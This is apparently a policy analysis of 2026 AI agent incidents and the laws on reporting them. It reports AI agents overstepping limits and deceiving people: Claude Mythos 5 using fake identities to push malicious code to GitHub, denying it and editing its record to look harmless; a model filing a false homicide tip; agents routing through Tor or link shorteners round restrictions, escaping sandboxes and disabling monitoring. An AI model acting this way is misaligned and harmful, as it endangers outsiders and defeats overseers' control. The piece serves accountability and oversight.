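Anthropic refused on December 4, the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for all the redactions together rather than justifying each one. White also accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that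 Anthropic continues to assess.

White added that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This gives them some support, because Anthropic has seen all the evidence. But agreeing does not clearly go against Anthropic's interests, since a finding that the company is improving its models twice as fast as before could please investors as well as worry legislators.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a second letter, also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He narrowed his request, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognised that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still share it privately with a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

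Anthropic's stated reason does not really address this second request, since a confidential copy would not in itself help a competitor. The obvious remaining objection, which White did not mention, is that the copy might leak. Anthropic already accepts some risk of a leak from METR, whose staff have seen the material and whose security has had lapses, but it chose METR and agreed terms with it in advance.

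A confidential copy would give the evidence to a reader that Anthropic had not chosen. But METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so the committee would need its own technical advisers, whom both Parliament and Anthropic would have to trust with the text.

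## Disclosures by Meta, Google, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic from August to October 2026

Meta confirmed in August 2026, and Google in September, that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so the evidence for the intrusions doesn't rest on press reports alone. To judge the models' behaviour, an outsider would also have to know what the testers had told each model, how it reached the outside systems and whether it encountered signs that they were real.

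The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) answered most of these questions about an incident in its own testing, which it disclosed on August 4. AISI was the tester rather than the developer, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

### The UK institute's report

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

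In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another GitHub user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a different malicious version and claimed to have corrected an accident. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

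The unauthorised activity began on July 25. AISI noticed on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The public report followed a week later.

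People outside AISI probably spotted the malicious code before AISI did. The agent replied to the public accusation, so it must still have been running when the accusation was made. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI acknowledges that several attempts failed only narrowly, because of human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

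AISI told GitHub about the activity before publishing. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI says it has also contacted other affected parties.

The institute acknowledged its own mistakes. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended scope. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic has disclosed less about its own tests and has not explained the misunderstanding that left the internet connection open.

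The faulty prompt only partly explains the attacks, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still attacked outsiders. AISI's published excerpts also show that Mythos 5 considered whether its surroundings were real. At one point it wrote that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it apparently still decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI published this five days after Anthropic attributed its own incidents mainly to models mistaking real systems for simulated ones. The excerpts were early evidence that a model could recognise the real internet and continue anyway, although AISI said at the time that its analysis gave a mixed picture of what the agent had believed.

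The report also makes agents' behaviour look worse than Anthropic's own cases do. On September 9, Anthropic wrote that in its four incidents Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic said its findings did not cover the AISI incident, but someone who read only the September post could have concluded that Mythos 5 did not hide what it had done.

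### Two analyses of the same transcripts

Anthropic published its promised assessment of the AISI transcripts on October 23, the same day AISI published its own alignment investigation. The assessment examines the GitHub run in depth and also covers the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped.

Anthropic's public description of the incident had become harsher by October. In August, it responded to AISI's report by calling for a wider discussion of how to test more capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, it called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

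Under an agreement between the two organisations, a few researchers on each side analysed the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could see versions with the sensitive information removed. This arrangement would suit other incidents too, because it protects the people named in a transcript while letting investigators see everything.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent. But Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out the institute's investigation, say they worked closely with Anthropic and that the two groups discussed their findings. Agreement between the two analyses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be.

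Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on why newer models did better. One explanation is improved training, and the other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested. If the second is right, some of the improvement could disappear in real use.

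AISI had extensive access, but it could not settle questions about training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that one possible reason Mythos 5's actions didn't match its answers is that its alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. To test this, they would need detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations that drew partly on the AISI incident, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the original model nor the public models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. But the experiment can't show how much rewarded cheating Mythos 5 had learned from.

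Outsiders can check some of AISI's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues published the edited summary they gave the models, with their changes highlighted. They also list 15 kinds of argument that the maintainer was simulated which they counted as clearly invalid. In one of these, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

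The actual behaviour is harder to check, because AISI appears to have published only excerpts from the transcripts. The researchers say they took some of the excerpts from a few random examples, choosing them for clarity. By comparison, Anthropic released a full, lightly redacted transcript of the malicious-package case.

Excerpts from one incident also can't show how common the behaviour is. AISI therefore built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack people unconnected with its task, and tested eight models on them. In separate reruns of the original incident, models considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of these runs, therefore, the model never offered the excuse that it thought it was in a simulation.

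METR may provide a third analysis. AISI said on August 4 that it intended to commission an independent review from METR and was still working out the scope. By the time the October investigation came out, AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR and giving it relevant access. Because AISI is one of METR's funders, METR would have a potential conflict of interest in reviewing AISI's conduct, which it does not have with OpenAI or Anthropic. The conflict would matter less if METR examined only the model.

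### New conditions for testers

The summer's incidents also changed the terms on which outsiders can test Anthropic's models. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had resumed them by August 31 under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to four main practices:

- Run the test in a sealed sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify the configuration beforehand.
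- Try to break out of the sandbox first, using the model under test and close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

These practices cover most of what went wrong at AISI. They also give Anthropic a say in how outsiders test its product. If a test needs internet access, for example, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeds its scope. This seems reasonable when a badly designed test can harm strangers. But an evaluator that depends on Anthropic for access may find it hard to insist on a more realistic test that Anthropic considers too risky.

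AISI made similar changes. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding real-time monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It also began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Anthropic's October 9 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four break-ins it had disclosed earlier.

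The best-documented case involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells to businesses and developers. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer.

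The model's instructions partly explain the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Most people would consider a false witness statement in a murder case destructive, however, so the model arguably broke the instructions as well as exploiting a gap in them.

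Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports, and published its report two days later. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never passed it on.

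| | AISI's test | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | July 25 | July 18 |
| Discovery | July 28, by AISI's security monitoring | September 28, by Anthropic in its logs |
| Notice to those affected | GitHub, by August 4 | Police, on October 7 |
| First public account | August 4 | October 9 |
| Evidence from the run | Excerpts of the agent's reasoning | Quotations from the instructions and the tip |

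The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though by these dates they waited almost twelve weeks. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for ten of those weeks, so better monitoring would have shortened the delay the most. But Anthropic also took nine days to notify the police after finding the tip. In July, it had begun sending notices three days after discovering much more complicated break-ins. A false tip can also be urgent, because detectives could have spent those nine days looking for a person who did not exist.

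In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police department also said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, finished by September 9, did not find the tip. The search may not have included the tip's transcript, or may have included it but not flagged it because it was too minor.

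### Unnamed organisations

Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report because, it said, naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and they had asked it not to. It withheld some details of each case for the same reasons. It did say that some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

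The tip is an exception because the police, the organisation affected, spoke publicly. Outsiders can therefore compare their account with Anthropic's, and the two agree on what happened.

The details of another government case are less certain. An Associated Press story in Fortune says only that Claude submitted forms to an undisclosed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies the site as the State Department's and the forms as 20 incomplete visa applications. It says agents submitted them in May and August, after practice environments failed to load. If those dates are right, the behaviour recurred after Anthropic began looking for break-ins in July, which would fit with a review that concentrated on cybersecurity tests.

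Cross also reports that a new White House AI task force responded by telling companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, which it called "not optional".

After these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Anthropic considered most of the cases forms of persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

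The suspension is a strong measure, but Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it applies to evaluations, while the behaviour also occurred in internal use. Employees' agents may still need the live internet to do their work, so for them Anthropic has to rely on monitoring and training.

### The promise of regular reports

The October 9 report was also an early result of Anthropic's September promise to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Anthropic already publishes a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, but findings made between those publications could stay private for months. The new reports are meant to be more frequent and to stand alone.

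At least two publications since September fit this description. Anthropic presented the October 9 report as part of the effort. The October 23 assessment of AISI's transcripts also fits, but Anthropic had promised it separately, so it is weaker evidence of whether the process is working. OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. It disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune.

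Anthropic did not state its criteria for including cases when it announced the process. The opening of its October 9 report groups the cases by type of behaviour but gives no threshold for including them. It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the criteria elsewhere. The threshold seems fairly low, because the report includes cases that Anthropic considered to have had almost no impact.

If Anthropic published its criteria for disclosing incidents, readers could learn something from the absence of a report. For example, if the criteria required it to report any unauthorised action on a government website, a quarter without such a report would mean that Anthropic had not found one. Without public criteria, Anthropic could have found several and judged them too minor to report.

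A deadline would also need a clear starting point. Anthropic published its account of the Philadelphia tip 11 days after finding the tip but 83 days after the model sent it. If a deadline had run from discovery, this disclosure would have counted as fairly prompt, and the deadline would have given Anthropic no reason to search its logs sooner.

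## What the law requires developers to report

California's law on advanced AI models requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. It had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

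### Three sets of rules

California's law is usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which had not yet taken effect in December 2026. The EU's AI Act also sets a reporting duty for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can meet it. A developer that doesn't sign the code still has the duty but must show that it complies in another way.

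| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | Serious incidents |
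| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" in the Act, 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | No individual reports. Anonymised yearly totals go to the governor and legislature from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | No general duty to publish reports |
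| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but smaller developers of such models must also report.

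The reports can be very short. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four things. OpenAI's first public post about Hugging Face left out a great deal, but it would have more than met these requirements.

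According to *New York S 8828*, PolicyRisk's summary of the law, New York's new office can make rules that require more reporting, such as follow-ups after an incident.

### The two incidents under state law

Laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition has four categories, which the table applies to the Hugging Face intrusion and to the malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded during a test.

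| Category | Hugging Face intrusion | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage) | No | No |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no known injury | Control arguably lost, but no known injury |
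| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Probably not |

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of concealment is stronger now because METR and Redwood later found that some agents had falsified their transcripts on a small scale.

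This category has an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The exception covers only the behaviour that the test was meant to produce, and it doesn't apply to the three categories that require harm. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which is a broader reading than the wording supports.

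The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the incident injured nobody and did little financial damage, so it was far from a billion-dollar disaster. But the condition depends on what the behaviour demonstrates about risk, so an incident that did little damage could still meet it. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company without human direction could reasonably count as evidence of greater risk, though California's officials evidently weren't persuaded.

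The malicious package is easier to exclude, because the category covers only deception of the developer. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had tried to conceal its actions, and the people the package could mislead were outsiders. The same limit may exclude Mythos 5's deception in the UK AI Security Institute's test, even though it was more obvious than anything in Anthropic's own cases. Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the controls and monitoring in that test belonged to the institute.

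A less well-known OpenAI incident may fit the category better than either. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those agents acted against OpenAI's own monitoring, apparently in ordinary use. People could still dispute whether the agents used deception and whether the risk was great enough to qualify.

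Both state laws cover unreleased models. They define a covered model by the computing power used to train it, and the report form includes a question specifically about internal use. OpenAI's research model and Mythos 5 would not be exempt simply because the public couldn't use them.

That makes OpenAI's request to change SB 53 slightly puzzling. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked California in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. More importantly, OpenAI asked for a duty to monitor such models and a broader definition of a serious incident, which would include conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, even if nobody was injured. Both the Hugging Face intrusion and the malicious package would qualify. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's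 own Artifactory server in early July probably wouldn't, although it was one of the clearest warnings of what came next.

### Whether anyone filed a report

The state's comment about the threshold doesn't show whether OpenAI sent a report anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, but those communications may not have included a report.

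Outsiders can't easily find out what developers report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. The attorney general and the emergency office may pass reports to legislators and other authorities, but they don't have to. Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the emergency office's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised, combined figures.

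At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed.

If the intrusion had qualified, the reporting deadlines would not have been demanding. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on July 20 and went public on July 21. California would have given it until August 4, and New York until about July 23 if its law had been in force. Anthropic found the malicious package on July 24 and published on July 30, well within California's limit but three days after New York's.

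### The same incidents under EU rules

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is lower than in the American laws. For example, serious property damage can qualify without reaching a billion dollars.

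The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of harm. Each deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

A break-in by an AI agent looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code mentions cyberattacks. On that reading, OpenAI's report was due on July 25 and Anthropic's on July 29. But the AI Act's own definition doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, so a developer could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the harms the definition does list, and neither incident clearly did.

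It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the models involved. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, so there is a good case that the exclusion applies to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, but a restricted release in the EU could still count as placing a model on the market.

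The AI Office could settle much of this with guidance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says the Commission's template for those models follows the code.

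A full EU report would be much more useful to an investigator than a Californian one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it includes the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Developers that have signed the code must update an unresolved report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office has to protect confidential information in these reports, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI or Anthropic sent one.

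### What outside evaluators can demand

These laws require the developer to report to an authority, but none of them gives an organisation such as METR a right to see transcripts or run a model after an incident.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. An early version of SB 53 had a similar requirement, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law omits it. Large developers must instead publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

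SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR researcher with a desk and laptop at Anthropic is not an Anthropic employee, so these protections probably don't apply to them.

The EU code goes further in two provisions. The first, Appendix 3.5, concerns evaluations of a model's systemic risks. Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry these out in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

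- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The developer has searched early enough, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified.

Qualified evaluators need expertise in the risk, technical skill at testing models, and suitable security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. If a developer can't find a qualified evaluator, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

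The second provision, Measure 3.5, covers monitoring after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable versions of the model on the market, their chains of thought where available, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's rules for disclosing security flaws.

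This sampling access would help an evaluator test a released model for recklessness. It wouldn't have helped much at OpenAI, where the main cause was an unreleased research model. Measure 3.5 also covers the output of the evaluators' own tests, but not the developer's transcripts of an incident, and the developer still chooses the evaluators.

The Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act itself. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. METR could therefore get compulsory access in Europe, but only if the Commission chose to evaluate a model and appointed METR to do it.

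### What California obtained by investigating

Ordinary law enforcement has proved more powerful than the incident-reporting laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. He sued on November 16 for unfair business practices and public nuisance, not for failing to report under SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two totals may be based on different definitions of an incident. If they are comparable, the public had heard about no more than a third of the cases, despite OpenAI's unusually detailed report in August.

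OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

A lawsuit is a slow and selective way to learn about an incident. The attorney general needs evidence of a legal violation and has no particular reason to ask why an agent chose one action over another. Legislators have had even more trouble getting records. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key documents from OpenAI "to little avail".

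### Proposals in Congress

METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the Senate on the day of Bonta's subpoena. According to METR, the testimony covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns in agent risks across the industry, and how to better anticipate future incidents. Painter mainly calls for reliable facts about agents' behaviour, but does not say who should have the power to collect them.

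In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Semafor reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, while Representative Ro Khanna proposed certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency. Khanna's agency could presumably investigate incidents, but none of the three proposals, as reported, includes a specific power to compel evidence after an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would exclude events during structured testing, where most of the summer's break-ins began.

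Arnold and Llerena make the clearest case for such a power, arguing that a fixed reporting form will never be enough because an authority often can't know which details it needs until after a serious incident. They also want laws to require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone gets hurt. Under the current definition, an authority may need a full investigation just to establish that it should have received a report.

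### The comparison with air accidents

Critics of the OpenAI investigation want a federal body like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB can issue subpoenas, enter an accident site, inspect records and test parts of the aircraft. Airlines must preserve the wreckage and recordings until the NTSB takes over. It chooses the scope of its investigation and publishes its own findings. It can't fine anyone or order changes, but it makes recommendations, and regulators decide whether to act on them.

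The powers over evidence would work well for AI incidents. OpenAI chose the dates, left out the questions about training and locked the model. An investigator with subpoena power could have asked for the training records and interviewed the staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert. A duty to preserve evidence would stop developers from routinely deleting logs that investigators need.

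Aviation also has a sensible threshold for reporting. US airlines must immediately report certain dangerous events, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if the plane lands safely and nobody is hurt. The closest AI equivalent would be an agent escaping from its sandbox, whether or not it then damages anything.

The NTSB's treatment of cockpit recordings could also suit chains of thought. The NTSB doesn't release the audio, but it can publish a written transcript of the relevant parts. Readers can then see the evidence that the investigator considers important. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decided how many passages from its agents' reasoning the investigators could quote.

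Other parts of the aviation approach fit AI less well. Crash investigators can examine a broken component, but they can't repeat the flight 100 times with one thing changed. AI investigators can do something very similar by resampling, but the law would have to provide for it, since a right to documents doesn't include a right to run a model.

An AI investigator would also need to publish early findings within weeks to influence the next model, as METR has suggested. A major air accident investigation usually takes one to two years, but the same type of aircraft will probably still be flying when it ends. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within months. If California's figure of more than 80 incidents at one company is right, there are far more incidents to choose from than in aviation. Most qualified investigators work for the companies concerned.

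The NTSB gets some of the expertise it needs by letting manufacturers and airlines take part in its investigations under its direction. The same approach could work for AI. Developers would explain their models, but they wouldn't control the scope of the investigation or the final text of the report.

### The case against compulsion

One objection to compulsory investigations is that they would expose trade secrets, especially details of training. Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing to share the unredacted METR assessment with a UK parliamentary committee.

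The usual reply to concerns about exposing secrets is that an investigator can see a secret without publishing it. Existing laws already keep incident reports out of public records. SB 53 also lets developers redact the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. However, confidentiality rules don't prevent leaks, and a new state office would attract hackers, so its investigators might have to work on the developer's premises.

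A harder objection is that developers may search less carefully for incidents if finding one leads to an investigation. Anthropic discovered its break-ins because it chose to search its old transcripts, and the victims it contacted in July hadn't noticed anything. A company that expected a subpoena might have been less willing to search. SB 53 could make this worse because its deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

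Arnold and Llerena note a similar problem with reporting duties that apply only to companies that carry out a risk assessment. Companies can avoid such a duty by skipping the assessment or doing it badly. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements and letting companies submit some findings in anonymised, combined form. For incidents, the equivalent would be a duty to monitor high-risk tests and search their transcripts, with a penalty for failing to do so.

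Another reply is to reduce the legal risk of reporting for the company. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that this principle is not yet proven in practice. US law goes further for air accidents by barring the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. California's SB 53 offers no similar assurance, and the official who enforces it is also suing OpenAI.

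The present system also discourages candour. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. Bonta's complaint, for example, uses OpenAI's own October report about disabled monitoring against the company. Requiring every developer to report would reduce the advantage of staying quiet.

Investigations can also interfere with the emergency response, and a low threshold could bring a small office more trivial reports than it can handle. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has the situation under control. That seems workable for most incidents, and it would let an authority reserve compulsory investigations for the few in which the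 developer's account leaves something important unexplained.
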